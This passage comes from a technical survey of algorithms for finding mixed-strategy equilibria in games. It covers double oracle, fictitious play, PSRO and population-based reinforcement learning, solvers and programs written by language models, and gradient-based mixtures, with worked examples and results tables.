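From step 4 on, the run becomes a bisection. Player 2's set stops growing because player 1's mixture averages exactly 0.2, which leaves player 2 indifferent between −1 and 1. Player 1 always mixes the nearest available numbers on either side of 0.2, and the new best response is their midpoint. Each step halves the distance between the two numbers and divides the gap by four, so the gap falls to 0.018, then 0.0044, and about 0.00002 by step 10. No midpoint equals 0.2, so with ε = 0 the algorithm would run forever. Whenever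 it is stopped, it returns a mixture of two close actions for player 1, whose exact equilibrium strategy uses only one.

Strategies that end up with no weight still rule out bad solutions, as unused grid points do, but double oracle finds these strategies by itself.

### Why it converges

In a finite game, the algorithm ends with an exact equilibrium, because every step before the last adds at least one new strategy and there are only finitely many to add. For infinite games, Adam and colleagues prove that for any ε above 0 it stops after finitely many steps, with an ε-equilibrium on finitely many points. With ε = 0 it may never stop, but the sequence of solutions then has convergent subsequences, and each converges to an equilibrium.

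The proof relies on compactness. Player 2's responses y₂, y₃, … all lie in a compact set, so some subsequence converges to a point ŷ. We can choose it so that the mixtures also converge, to p* and q*, in the sense that the average of every continuous function converges. Once the algorithm adds a strategy y to player 2's set, y stays there, so every later restricted solution does at least as well for player 2 as y does. In the limit, U(p*, q*) ≤ U(p*, y). By continuity this also holds for ŷ, which is a limit of added strategies. Each new response was the best available in the whole game, so ŷ is a best response to p*. Since q* does at least as well as ŷ against p*, it is also a best response. The same argument works for player 1.

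This argument becomes more concrete if the payoff's slope in each player's own action is at most L. If the gap is above ε, at least one player gains more than ε/2 by switching to the new response. Switching to any strategy already in that player's set gains nothing, so the new one must be more than ε/(2L) away from all of them. A bounded set can hold only a limited number of points that far apart, which limits the number of steps. In the running example, the steepest slopes are 11 in x and 10 in y, so the gap must fall to 0.1 within about 840 steps, though the actual run took only four. The bound grows exponentially with the dimension, as the number of grid points does, and Adam and colleagues leave the true speed as an open problem.

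The sequence as a whole need not converge. For example, if player 1 has a second copy of every strategy, with identical payoffs, the oracle can return a response from the first copy at odd steps and from the second at even steps. Player 1's strategies then alternate between the two copies forever.

### Fictitious play as the alternative

Fictitious play, which Röpke and colleagues used in their recoded games, also builds a mixture from best responses, but it never solves a restricted game. Its approximate solution is the history of play, with equal weight on every past choice. Ganzfried (2020), in *Algorithm for Computing Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Continuous Games*, extended the method to continuous games by storing every past choice separately. He called this version "redundant" because in a finite game it produces the same play as counting how often each action was chosen, but uses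 more memory. In a continuous game the list is practical because it has one entry per round, however many actions exist.

Ganzfried applied the double oracle method to a Blotto game in which only one of the two players knows the order of the battlefields. The payoffs are discontinuous, so neither Glicksberg's existence theorem nor the convergence proof for finite zero-sum games applies, but the method quickly found close approximations to an equilibrium. Adam and colleagues point out that even when payoffs are continuous, researchers have analysed the method only in special cases.

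In the running example, fictitious play starts from x = 0 and y = 0. Player 2 plays 1 until player 1's average rises above 0.2, then −1 until it falls back, and these swings lengthen as the history grows. The exploitability of the averages is about 0.79 after ten plays each, 0.28 after 50 and 0.16 after 100. In those 100 rounds, player 2 has played 1 85 times and −1 14 times, which is still some way from 78 and 22. Double oracle had a smaller error at its fourth step than fictitious play has after 100 plays.

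Adam and colleagues plotted 100 iterations of both methods on this game, from random starting points, and found fictitious play much slower. The same happened with a payoff built from sines and cosines, based on a test problem called the Townsend function:

u(x, y) = −cos²((x − 0.1)y) − x sin(3x + y),

with x between −2.25 and 2.5 and y between −2.5 and 1.75. Double oracle settled on a mixture of four numbers for player 1. Fictitious play spread its choices into something like a continuous distribution, with peaks at those four numbers.

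There is less evidence on Blotto games. Adam and colleagues list Blotto among the games on which double oracle converged faster than fictitious play, but their plot of 50 Blotto iterations has no curve for fictitious play. In the version they studied, a player wins a battlefield outright only by sending at least c more forces than the opponent, and the payoff changes linearly for smaller differences. Starting with all forces on a single battlefield worked much better than starting at a random point, because a best response typically sends exactly c more than the opponent to two battlefields and 2c less to the third. If the starting points lie on a grid with spacing c, the responses therefore stay on it. When Adam and colleagues started with the whole grid, the first restricted solution was already an equilibrium.

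Comparing the methods by number of iterations somewhat favors double oracle, because each of its iterations includes solving a linear program. In the Blotto experiments, however, finding the best response probably takes more computation than the linear program. It requires solving a mixed-integer program with two yes-or-no variables for each pairing of a battlefield with an allocation in the opponent's mixture, or 1,000 variables for ten battlefields and 50 allocations. The problem is worse for fictitious play, because the opponent's mixture includes every distinct past choice, while the solution to double oracle's restricted game may use only a few.

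Fictitious play can also be slow in small finite games. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that its error shrinks as t^(−1/2) over t rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game of ten actions per player in which the error shrinks only as t^(−1/3). The game couples three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play in one copy undoes progress in the others. Earlier counterexamples relied on adversarial tie-breaking between best responses, but Wang's game has no ties after the first move. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that the rate can be t^(−1/k) for any whole number k ≥ 2, using (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player. With 20 actions the rate is t^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds. Double oracle solves any game with 20 actions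 per player exactly in at most 39 steps.

### Keeping the weights between steps

Some newer methods grow a set of strategies as double oracle does, but replace the linear program with multiplicative weights, a learning rule that raises each strategy's weight exponentially with the payoff it has earned. Online Double Oracle (Dinh et al., 2022) resets all weights to be equal whenever it adds a strategy.

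*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) avoids resetting the weights when a new strategy is added. The new strategy gets the weight it would have had if it had been in the set from the start. The program can compute this weight without replaying past rounds, because a strategy's total payoff over τ rounds is τ times its payoff against the opponent's average play. If two existing strategies have weights 2 and 1 and a new one gets weight 3, the player mixes them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would give each strategy 1/3.

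The error bound improves from order √(k ln k / T) to order √(k/T), where k is the number of strategies in the larger final set and T is the number of rounds. The new bound covers only deviations to strategies already in the sets, and it assumes that newly added strategies don't keep taking nearly all of the weight. The method also sometimes relied too heavily on the past. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a version that discounts the history could reach substantially lower exploitability in the full game.

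### Games that take exponentially many steps

Double oracle needs at most one step per strategy in a finite game, but a game with a short description can have a huge number of strategies. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, constructed games in which the algorithm goes through a large share of the strategies.

In their bigger-number game, two players each pick a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players pick n − 1. If both start at 0, the best response is 1, because it wins 2 points and any higher number wins only 1. In the restricted game with 0 and 1, both players pick 1, and the best response to that is 2. The algorithm keeps adding one number at a time, and until the last step each player could still gain 2 points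 by deviating. Stopping early therefore gives a bad answer, even after most of the steps. Fictitious play also moves up one number at a time, since the best response to an even mixture of 0, 1, …, t is t + 1.

Players can enter their numbers as k binary digits, one at a time, without seeing the opponent's digits. The number of states then grows only in proportion to k, while each player has 2^k numbers to choose from, or about a million with 20 digits. Random starting numbers help little, because both fall in the lower half with probability 1/4.

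Double oracle never has to choose between equally good responses here, so a better tie-breaking rule can't help. Other results of Zhang and Sandholm do depend on ties. In the table, "worst-case" means that whenever several choices are valid, the algorithm makes the one that slows it down most. A tree is a game in which only one sequence of moves leads to each position. In every row, double oracle needs exponentially many steps in k to get below the error in the last column.

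| Game | Strategies each player must mix | Assumptions about the run | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a string of k digits (zero-sum, players see the state) | 2^k | none | exponentially small in k |
| Bigger number (zero-sum, players don't see the state) | 1 | random start | constant |
| Bigger number, every win worth 1 (zero-sum, players see the state) | 1 | random start, worst-case responses | constant |
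| Incrementing game (not zero-sum, tree) | 1 | worst-case start and restricted equilibria | proportional to 1/k |
| Matching pennies plus k − 1 easy games (zero-sum, tree, players see the state) | 2 | worst-case start, restricted equilibria and responses | proportional to 1/k |

The string-guessing result is the least worrying. Any exact equilibrium of that game must mix all 2^k strings, so no method could list its support quickly, and double oracle still finds a 0.05-equilibrium after about 40 steps.

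When every win is worth 1 point, all higher numbers are equally good responses, and the slow run happens only if the oracle always returns the lowest of them. An oracle that chose among them at random would reach the top after a number of steps roughly proportional to k.

In the last game, chance picks one of k small games, and in the bad run player 2 keeps adding responses that gain nothing. Zhang and Sandholm suggest adding a response only if it gains at least some fixed amount, which rules out this run but leaves the other lower bounds in place. They leave open whether double oracle can be exponentially slow on trees when the choices aren't worst-case.

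We can build the same ladder with a continuous payoff. Let both players choose a number from 0 to 1, and let the winner's payoff rise steadily from 0 to 2 as the lead grows from 0 to c, fall back to 1 at a lead of 2c, and stay there. The best response to any number is to exceed it by c, so the algorithm takes about 1/c steps from 0 to 1, or 1,000 steps if c is 0.001. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, which guarantees that the number of steps is finite but doesn't bound it. The counting argument above also allows a long run, because the payoff has a slope of 2/c. The example fits the Blotto experiments by Adam and colleagues too, where c seemed to affect convergence more than the number of battlefields did.

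Using a mixture other than the equilibrium of the restricted game doesn't solve the problem in general. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that for every rule that computes the mixture from the restricted game's payoffs alone, and for every N, they can construct a game with N strategies in which the algorithm either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In some of these games, responding to different mixtures would have led to the equilibrium in three steps, but finding those mixtures takes information about strategies outside the set. Their method computes several candidate responses and keeps the one that most reduces the lowest exploitability achievable by mixing strategies in the set. This requires computing more best responses per step.

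Players can also mix their responses at every decision point instead of choosing one full plan at the start, as in *XDO*, a 2021 paper by Stephen McAleer and colleagues. The number of steps then grows at most linearly with the number of situations a player can tell apart.

These lower bounds describe games built to be difficult. Zhang and Sandholm write that in practice tens or hundreds of iterations give strong play, even in games with too many states to list. This includes versions of the method that use reinforcement learning as the oracle.

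### When best responses are enough

Assos, Attias and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle*, ask which infinite games an algorithm can solve if it may only request best responses and look up payoffs. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, finds the rule that fits the data best and is the machine-learning counterpart of a best response.) They limit how long a "staircase" the payoffs can contain, without assuming continuity.

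Strategies a₁, …, aₘ for one player and b₁, …, bₘ for the other form a staircase of height ε if, for some level θ, the payoff u(aᵢ, bⱼ) is at least θ + ε whenever i ≤ j and at most θ whenever i > j. The game's fat-threshold dimension at ε is the length of the longest such staircase. In a staircase, the players can keep overtaking each other, because each new strategy beats the opponent's earlier ones and then loses to the opponent's next one.

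Their algorithm is a variant of double oracle in which the players take turns. One player's set of strategies stays fixed while the other player, who is free to use any strategy in the full game, finds an approximate equilibrium against it. To compute this equilibrium, the player with the fixed set uses multiplicative weights and the free player answers each round with a best response. The free player then adds every strategy in the resulting mixture to their own set, and the roles switch. The algorithm stops when a turn changes the value of the restricted game by no more than ε. Without long staircases, the players can't keep moving the value back and forth by more than ε, so the algorithm must stop. Assos and colleagues bound the number of best responses it needs, but the bound is exponential in the dimension and grows very quickly as ε shrinks.

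Every continuous game in the sense of Adam and colleagues meets this condition. We can divide both strategy sets into finitely many cells, small enough that moving both players' strategies within their cells changes the payoff by less than ε. If a staircase had more steps than there are pairs of cells, two of its steps i < j would have aᵢ and aⱼ in the same cell and bᵢ and bⱼ in the same cell. The payoffs u(aᵢ, bⱼ) and u(aⱼ, bᵢ) would then differ by less than ε, but a staircase requires them to differ by at least ε.

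The guarantee and the exponential lower bounds are compatible because they use different measures of a game's size. Zhang and Sandholm count the states needed to describe the game, about k in the bigger-number game. Assos and colleagues count the steps of its longest staircase. In the bigger-number game, the numbers 0, 1, 2, … form a staircase of length 2^k, since a player who picks j gets at least 0 against every i ≤ j and at most −1 against every i > j. For 20 digits, that length is about a million, and a bound exponential in it is much weaker than the obvious bound, that the algorithm must stop once it has added every strategy. Neither result rules out fast runs on games with short staircases. Kroupa and Votroubek extend double oracle to games with more than two players and to games that are not zero-sum.

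## How does multi-agent reinforcement learning use finite mixtures of policies?

When a game has a payoff formula, double oracle can find best responses by searching a grid. If a strategy is a neural network that plays a whole video game, there is no such formula, but a new network can learn to beat a given opponent by playing against it. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) uses this idea in policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which keeps the outline of double oracle but replaces its exact steps with simulation and reinforcement learning.

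### The loop

PSRO usually starts with one policy per player that acts at random, and repeats four steps.

1. Play the stored policies against each other many times and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Compute a meta-strategy for each player from the table.
3. Train a new policy for each player. At the start of every training episode, draw an opponent from the other player's meta-strategy and keep it for the whole episode.
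4. Add the new policies to the population and go back to step 1 to fill in the missing entries.

The opponents do not learn during step 3, so the learner faces an environment with fixed rules, and any single-agent algorithm can train the learner. The learner does not see which opponent it has drawn, but a policy with memory can sometimes infer this from the opponent's moves and adapt.

The table is itself a small finite game. Building such games from simulations is called empirical game-theoretic analysis, and it is older than PSRO. Schvartzman and Wellman were already using reinforcement learning to find new strategies for such a table in 2009, before deep networks were common, according to the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

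The procedure in step 2 is called the meta-strategy solver, and PSRO allows any solver. A solver that returns a Nash equilibrium of the table gives double oracle. Equal weights on all stored policies give fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the newest policy gives iterated best response, which resembles plain self-play.

### A population for rock-paper-scissors

Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move, hammer, which wins half a point against each of the other three and ties with itself. Always playing hammer is then the equilibrium, because every other move loses to it. Both players share one population, which starts with a policy that always plays rock.

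If each new policy trains only against the latest one, the policies cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Hammer would win half a point at every stage, but another move always wins a full point, so training never produces hammer. After the third policy, the population keeps growing but only adds copies of earlier policies.

With a Nash solver, the first steps are the same. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the two-policy table is to play paper, and the best response is scissors. The equilibrium of the three-policy table mixes rock, paper and scissors equally. Each of the three earns zero against this mixture, while hammer earns 0.5, so hammer is the next policy. Nothing beats hammer, so the loop stops.

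Hammer is the best response only when the learner has to do well against several of the old moves at once.

### What learning changes

A trained policy is rarely an exact best response, but this may not matter much. Suppose training produces three policies for rock-paper-scissors, one for each move, and each plays its intended move 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. An equal mixture of the three still plays every move with probability 1/3, which is the exact equilibrium.

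Errors in the payoff table can also make the mixture exploitable. The "mostly paper" policy beats "mostly rock" by 0.49 points per game on average, but an estimate from 100 games has a standard error of about 0.08. If the three winning margins are estimated as 0.41, 0.49 and 0.57 instead of 0.49 each, a Nash solver gives the policies weights of about 0.28, 0.33 and 0.39, and an opponent can win about 0.04 points per game against the resulting mixture. Halving the standard error requires four times as many games.

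With two players, the table also grows with the square of the number of policies per player. At 100 policies each, it has 10,000 entries, and playing 100 games per entry takes a million games on top of training. With n players and K policies each, the table has Kⁿ entries, so adding a third player with 100 policies raises the number of entries to a million.

Double oracle computes exact best responses, which also measure its error. When best responses are trained instead, the estimated exploitability is only a lower bound, because training may have missed a better policy. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO with a Nash solver still converges in finite games if training always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists, but in large games PSRO rarely runs for enough iterations to benefit from this guarantee.

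Lanctot and colleagues tested whether training against a mixture makes policies less dependent on the partner they trained with. In laser tag games on small grids, where each agent sees only part of the map, they trained several pairs of agents that learned at the same time and treated each other as part of the environment. When they paired agents from different runs, the total reward fell by 34% on one map and 72% on a larger one. With a parallel version of PSRO that trains ten levels of policies at once, it fell by 5.5% and 15%.

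Playing only the top-level policy instead of the whole mixture raised the loss from 5.5% to 14.7% on the smallest map and from 8.2% to 27% on the middle one, but lowered it from 15% to 11.8% on the largest. Training against the mixture, however, helped on all three maps.

PSRO did less well in Leduc poker, a game with six cards and two betting rounds. Its exploitability fell quickly and then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play, which trains one network to imitate its average past play, ended up less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suspected that PSRO did worse because it mixes whole policies at the start of a hand, while poker often requires fine mixing late in the hand. XDO addresses this by mixing at every decision point. PSRO's policies did win more than neural fictitious self-play against weak fixed opponents, perhaps because they had learned to recognise and exploit particular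 flaws.

### Which mixture should the next policy train against?

Suppose the population in the four-move game contains rock and paper. A Nash solver gives rock no weight because rock loses to paper, so the next policy is scissors, which loses to rock. A uniform solver weights rock and paper equally. Against that mixture, paper and hammer both earn 0.5 and scissors earns 0, so training may return a second copy of paper.

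A uniform solver needs no payoff table, which saves all the simulations in step 1, but it never drops a bad policy. Even if every policy after rock and paper is hammer, a uniform mixture of 100 policies still contains rock and paper, and an opponent can win 0.01 points per game by playing hammer. The newest policy's weight also shrinks as the population grows, so the training target barely changes from one round to the next.

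Regularised solvers, such as the projected replicator dynamics of Lanctot and colleagues, are a compromise. This method repeatedly raises the weight of policies that earn more than the current average and lowers the others, but keeps every weight at or above γ divided by the number of policies. In rock-paper-scissors with γ = 0.4 and only the policies rock and paper, rock keeps a weight of 0.2 and paper gets 0.8. The best single move is still scissors, but in a longer game training would reward the next policy for handling both opponents. In Leduc poker, γ = 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability of the values they tried, while 0.1 was best for exploiting weak players.

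Rectified Nash, proposed by David Balduzzi and colleagues in 2019, trains a policy only against the equilibrium opponents that it already beats or ties. This pushes policies to specialise in their strengths, which adds variety to the population.

The solvers above either work from the table alone or ignore it, but Anytime PSRO (McAleer et al., 2022) also uses information from outside the table. It trains against the mixture of stored policies that is hardest to exploit in the full game. To find this mixture, it adjusts the weights while an opponent keeps learning to beat the mixture. When only rock and paper are available, the least exploitable mixtures play rock between 25% and 50% of the time. Strictly inside that range, the best response is hammer, so the method can skip scissors.

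The mixture used for training can differ from the one used in final play. For example, iterated best response eventually stores rock, paper and scissors, and solving the payoff table afterwards would give the equilibrium of the ordinary three-move game. Bighashdel and colleagues describe Wang and Wellman's argument that researchers should therefore compare populations by the lowest exploitability that any mixture of their policies can achieve, whichever solver produced the populations. Unlike the exploitability of the Nash mixture, this minimum cannot rise when a policy is added to the population.

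### AlphaStar's league

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaStar, developed by Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind. In 2019 it reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II, ranking above 99.8% of active human players on the official ladder. AlphaStar trained a league of agents, an approach inspired by PSRO, but gave different agents different opponents instead of computing an equilibrium for them to train against.

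Main agents trained against themselves and past versions of every agent in the league. Main exploiters trained against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, and league exploiters trained against the whole league to find strategies that no agent in it handled well. Frozen copies of all three types regularly joined the league as future opponents. The agents that played humans were main agents, each a single network, so the finite mixture was used only for training.

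The league used prioritised fictitious self-play to choose among the frozen opponents. The learner plays each opponent with probability proportional to f(x), where x is the learner's probability of beating that opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives two common choices of f. With f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, the learner mostly plays opponents it loses to, and with f(x) = x(1 − x), it mostly plays opponents at its own level. For opponents it beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the first rule with p = 2 gives probabilities of about 1%, 23% and 76%, and the second gives 21%, 58% and 21%. Uniform weights would spend a third of the games on the opponent the learner beats 90% of the time, from which it has little left to learn.

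Leagues remain in use. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a fighting game, a league and PSRO both reached significantly higher ratings than agents that learned independently. The league trained for about 700 million steps and PSRO for about 250 million. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a simpler league to racing. The learner draws 75% of its opponents from its own earlier versions and the rest from 20 fixed policies. Four of the fixed policies were trained only for fast laps and ignore other racers.

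The opponents an agent trains against strongly affect which opponents it can beat. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained leagues of agents for the card game Exploding Kittens. The agents trained with fixed outside opponents were the hardest for a random player, a rule-based program and two language models to beat, but they placed 17.7th out of 20 on average against the other trained agents.

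Ananda Kumar also found that 15% of the three-agent groups among the top 20 agents formed cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If coin tosses decided every pairing, 25% would form cycles, so luck may explain some of them in a game this random.

### Searching over many mixtures

Zhang and colleagues designed Global PSRO to avoid the worst case they had proved for solvers that use only the payoff table. In each round, it takes one mixture from an ordinary solver and draws the others at random. A single network takes a mixture as part of its input and learns a response to each one, which requires less computation than training a separate network for each mixture. For every candidate response, Global PSRO estimates the lowest exploitability that the enlarged population could achieve, using the same kind of learning opponent as Anytime PSRO. It then adds the best candidate to the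 population, along with the opponent it trained to evaluate that candidate.

In the four-move game, a random mixture of rock and paper has a one in four chance of making hammer the best response. The program would then compare adding hammer with adding scissors. Adding hammer brings the lowest achievable exploitability to zero, while after adding scissors, an opponent could still win 0.5 by playing hammer.

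The largest test was Goofspiel, a game in which two players, each with 13 cards, secretly bid cards for a series of prizes. The table gives the estimated lowest exploitability of each population, averaged over the two players rather than summed. AlphaRank weights policies by how often players would end up using them if they kept switching to better replies. NeuPL stores the whole population in one network.

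| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| NeuPL with AlphaRank | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| PSRO with AlphaRank | 0.459 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSRO with Nash | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with uniform weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| PSRO with projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |

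Every method had the same number of steps, and the steps Global PSRO spent evaluating candidates counted toward its total. Zhang and colleagues also tested two variants of Global PSRO in the smaller games. Much of the gain disappeared when it chose candidates at random instead of by their estimated benefit, or when it used only the ordinary solver's mixture. On Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, the ordinary Nash solver was slightly better.

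The estimates are noisy, since Global PSRO's figure rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps even though the true value cannot rise when a population grows. Its lead of 0.086 over the next best method in the table is larger than that rise, but the averages come from only four runs. Projected replicator dynamics came last here but did best of the three solvers in Lanctot and colleagues' poker tests, so a ranking of solvers from one game may not hold in another.

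### Sharing experience between players

In standard PSRO, each player's new policy trains in its own set of episodes. All the players act in every episode, but only one of them learns from it. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) has all the players play their meta-strategies once, saves the results, and trains all the new policies on this shared data.

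The saved games may not show how well a better policy would do. In rock-paper-scissors with a population of rock and paper, the Nash meta-strategy always plays paper, so the data contains only games of paper against paper and provides no evidence that scissors would win. This version worked in Kuhn poker, where the data covers every situation, but in Leduc poker its exploitability leveled off well above PSRO's.

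The remedy is to explore while collecting the data. With probability δ, each player departs from the meta-strategy, either by choosing a random action or by following the new policy it is training. The second, targeted option came close to PSRO's accuracy in Leduc poker with 1 million training episodes over 100 iterations instead of 2 million. Training the players separately in every tenth iteration closed the remaining gap in accuracy and raised the total to 1.1 million episodes.

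Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek also prove that if each player finds a response within ε of the best one to the perturbed opponents, the final result is an (ε + 2Rδ)-equilibrium, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At δ = 0.1, the best setting for random exploration, the extra error is at most a fifth of the payoff range. But the version that performed best used targeted exploration with δ = 0.5, where the bound is ε + R. That bound is uninformative because no player can ever gain more than R by deviating.

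They also ran three games with continuous movement, such as one in which two pursuers chase a runner. They could not compute exact exploitability, so they trained three new opponents against each result, with twice the usual number of episodes, and used the most successful one to estimate it. PSRO and the targeted version scored about the same, and both did better than two standard methods that keep no population. All these games had two players or two teams, so sharing could reduce the number of episodes by at most half. With ten players it could reduce them by up to 90%, but the experiments do not show whether the results would be as accurate.

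### Solvers written by a language model

A meta-strategy solver is a short program, so researchers can search for better ones automatically. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite code and an automatic test keep the versions that score well. They started from uniform weights and let the model rewrite two solvers separately, one for choosing training opponents and one for choosing the final mixture. They scored each version by the exploitability after a fixed number of PSRO iterations on four small games.

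The core of the resulting solver was a form of regret matching, which gives each policy a weight proportional to how much more it would have earned so far than the mixture did, and ignores policies that would have earned less. The language model had also added a schedule that changed over time and a step that blended in the best single policy. When Li and colleagues removed the regret matching, exploitability on a typical held-out game rose about 18-fold. Removing the schedule or the blending slightly improved the held-out results, which suggests that these parts were tuned to the training games.

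They then wrote a simpler solver by hand. It compares each policy's payoff with the unweighted average over the population, rather than with the current mixture's payoff, and runs for longer as the population grows. If three policies earn 3, 1 and −1 in the first round, the average is 1 and only the first policy gets any weight. On a typical held-out game, exploitability was about 13% lower than with the language model's version.

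The comparison covered 18 games and five baselines: uniform weights, Nash, AlphaRank, projected replicator dynamics and ordinary regret matching. Both new solvers were among the top three in every game and had the lowest exploitability in 12. But all the best responses and payoffs were exact, so the tests leave out the training errors and noisy payoff tables that PSRO faces in large games. The language model's solver came from a single search, and another search might find a different one. Zhang and colleagues' worst-case theorem also applies to the new solvers, since they use only the payoff table.

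### Programs in place of networks

A policy can also be a program that a person can read. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li et al., 2026) replaces the reinforcement learning step of PSRO with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the current opponents' code or a description of it, and the model writes a Python function intended to beat them. The program then plays against the opponents' mixture, and the model can revise it based on the score. The payoff table and the meta-strategy work as before, with the meta-strategy assigning probabilities to programs.

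They tested it in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs, most of which have patterns an opponent can detect and exploit. The table gives the average net wins per match and the largest average loss to any one program.

| Method | Average net wins | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Code, with revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Code, with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Code, no information about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
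| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Language model choosing every move (27 billion parameters) | 193.2 | 67.2 |
| Regret-minimising learner from earlier work | 164.8 | 16.3 |

Beating neural PSRO means little here, because choosing moves at random would average about zero against any opponent. The regret-minimising learner did better than the revised programs on both measures. The programs take much less computation to run than a language model that chooses every move, which needs 1,000 calls per match. Their code can also be read and checked. One of the best programs combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next move and weights each by the fifth power of its recent score.

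The results in repeated Leduc poker were better. Programs from AlphaEvolve averaged 49.3 per 100-hand match against a near-equilibrium player and two simple ones, compared with 39.8 for the near-equilibrium strategy and 13.3 for neural PSRO. They lost 4.4 per match to the near-equilibrium player, but an opponent trained to beat them might win more. Hennes and colleagues also acknowledge that the language model has probably read about strategies for rock-paper-scissors.

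Choosing which opponents to include in the prompt raised the same question as choosing the solver. The equilibrium often put nearly all its weight on the newest program, and a language model given only that opponent tended to write a narrow response to it. Including the top five opponents generally worked better than including only those above a minimum weight, much as a probability floor can help a neural learner.

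*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a shared virtual computer. It put each new program into battles with all its predecessors, without using a payoff table. Programs evolved against a single opponent each beat only about 28% of 294 human-written programs, although as a group they could beat or match 283 of them. Individual programs became more general when training continued against a growing list of predecessors.

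The opponent can be a program that generates problems. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets up a zero-sum game between programs that solve optimisation problems and programs that generate hard instances of them. The payoff is the percentage by which a solution is worse than a reference solution. Over eight rounds, a language model writes new programs for each side to play against a mixture of the other side's programs. The main baseline, EoH, uses the same search for solvers but trains them on instances from one fixed generator.

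| Problem | EoH | With evolving generators |
|---|---|---|
| Packing items into bins, hard instances, smallest items first | 40.02% | 12.45% |
| Packing items into bins, the type of instance EoH trained on | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Shortest tour, more than 1,000 cities | 4.20% | 3.00% |
| Delivery routes, the "X" benchmark family | 25.71% | 13.65% |

The evolving generators need more computation per round, but Ke and colleagues report that the method also outperformed plain EoH when both had the same running time. To find the source of the gain, they ran two other tests. One trained EoH on a richer fixed set of instances, and the other had solvers and generators compete using only the latest program on each side. Both changes improved on plain EoH, but neither matched the full method, and the difference was clearest on large tours.

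## Can the mixed actions and their weights be learned together?

Double oracle and PSRO freeze each strategy once it joins the set. If a stored bet is slightly too large, they can only correct it by adding another bet. Other methods keep a fixed number of actions and use gradients to adjust both the actions and their probabilities during training. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change in an action raises the payoff fastest. But in a game, following the gradient can fail even when the solution is a single action.

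### Why gradient play fails

Take the payoff xy, with both numbers between −1 and 1 and the equilibrium at x = y = 0. Player 1 maximises, and the slope of the payoff in x is y. Player 2 minimises, and the slope in y is x. If both take a gradient step of size γ at the same time, the new choices are

x′ = x + γy and y′ = y − γx.

Each step then multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², by 1 + γ². The players therefore spiral outwards until they reach the ends of the interval, whereas with infinitely small steps they would circle the equilibrium forever. If γ = 0.1 and they start at a distance of 0.1 from the equilibrium, they reach a distance of 1 after about 460 steps.

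In the running example, with payoff 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y, gradient play from nearby starting points converges to x ≈ 0.24 and y ≈ 0.21. Both slopes are zero there, but the point is not an equilibrium. For player 2, who minimises, y = 0.21 is the worst reply to x = 0.24, because the payoff curve peaks there. Player 1's adjustments keep pulling player 2 back to this peak. Exploitability is about 0.70, because player 2 could gain that much by switching to y = −1.

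Reinforcement learning programs usually draw a continuous action from a Gaussian (a bell curve) and learn its mean and standard deviation. In *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians for Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) found that this does not stop the divergence on xy. A Gaussian also has only one peak, so it cannot approximate an even mixture of −1 and 1. The Gaussian with the same mean (0) and standard deviation (1) as that mixture lands within 0.1 of −1 or 1 less than 10% of the time.

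### Moving the points and changing the weights

A particle method stores a mixed strategy as K points with weights and updates both. Let player 1's points be x₁, …, x_K with weights p₁, …, p_K, and let V(x) be the expected payoff of x against player 2's current mixture. One step is

- weights: pₖ ← pₖ e^(ηV(xₖ)) / Z, where Z makes the weights add up to 1,
- points: xₖ ← xₖ + γV′(xₖ).

Player 2 does the same with the signs reversed. The first rule is multiplicative weights, and the second is an ordinary gradient step.

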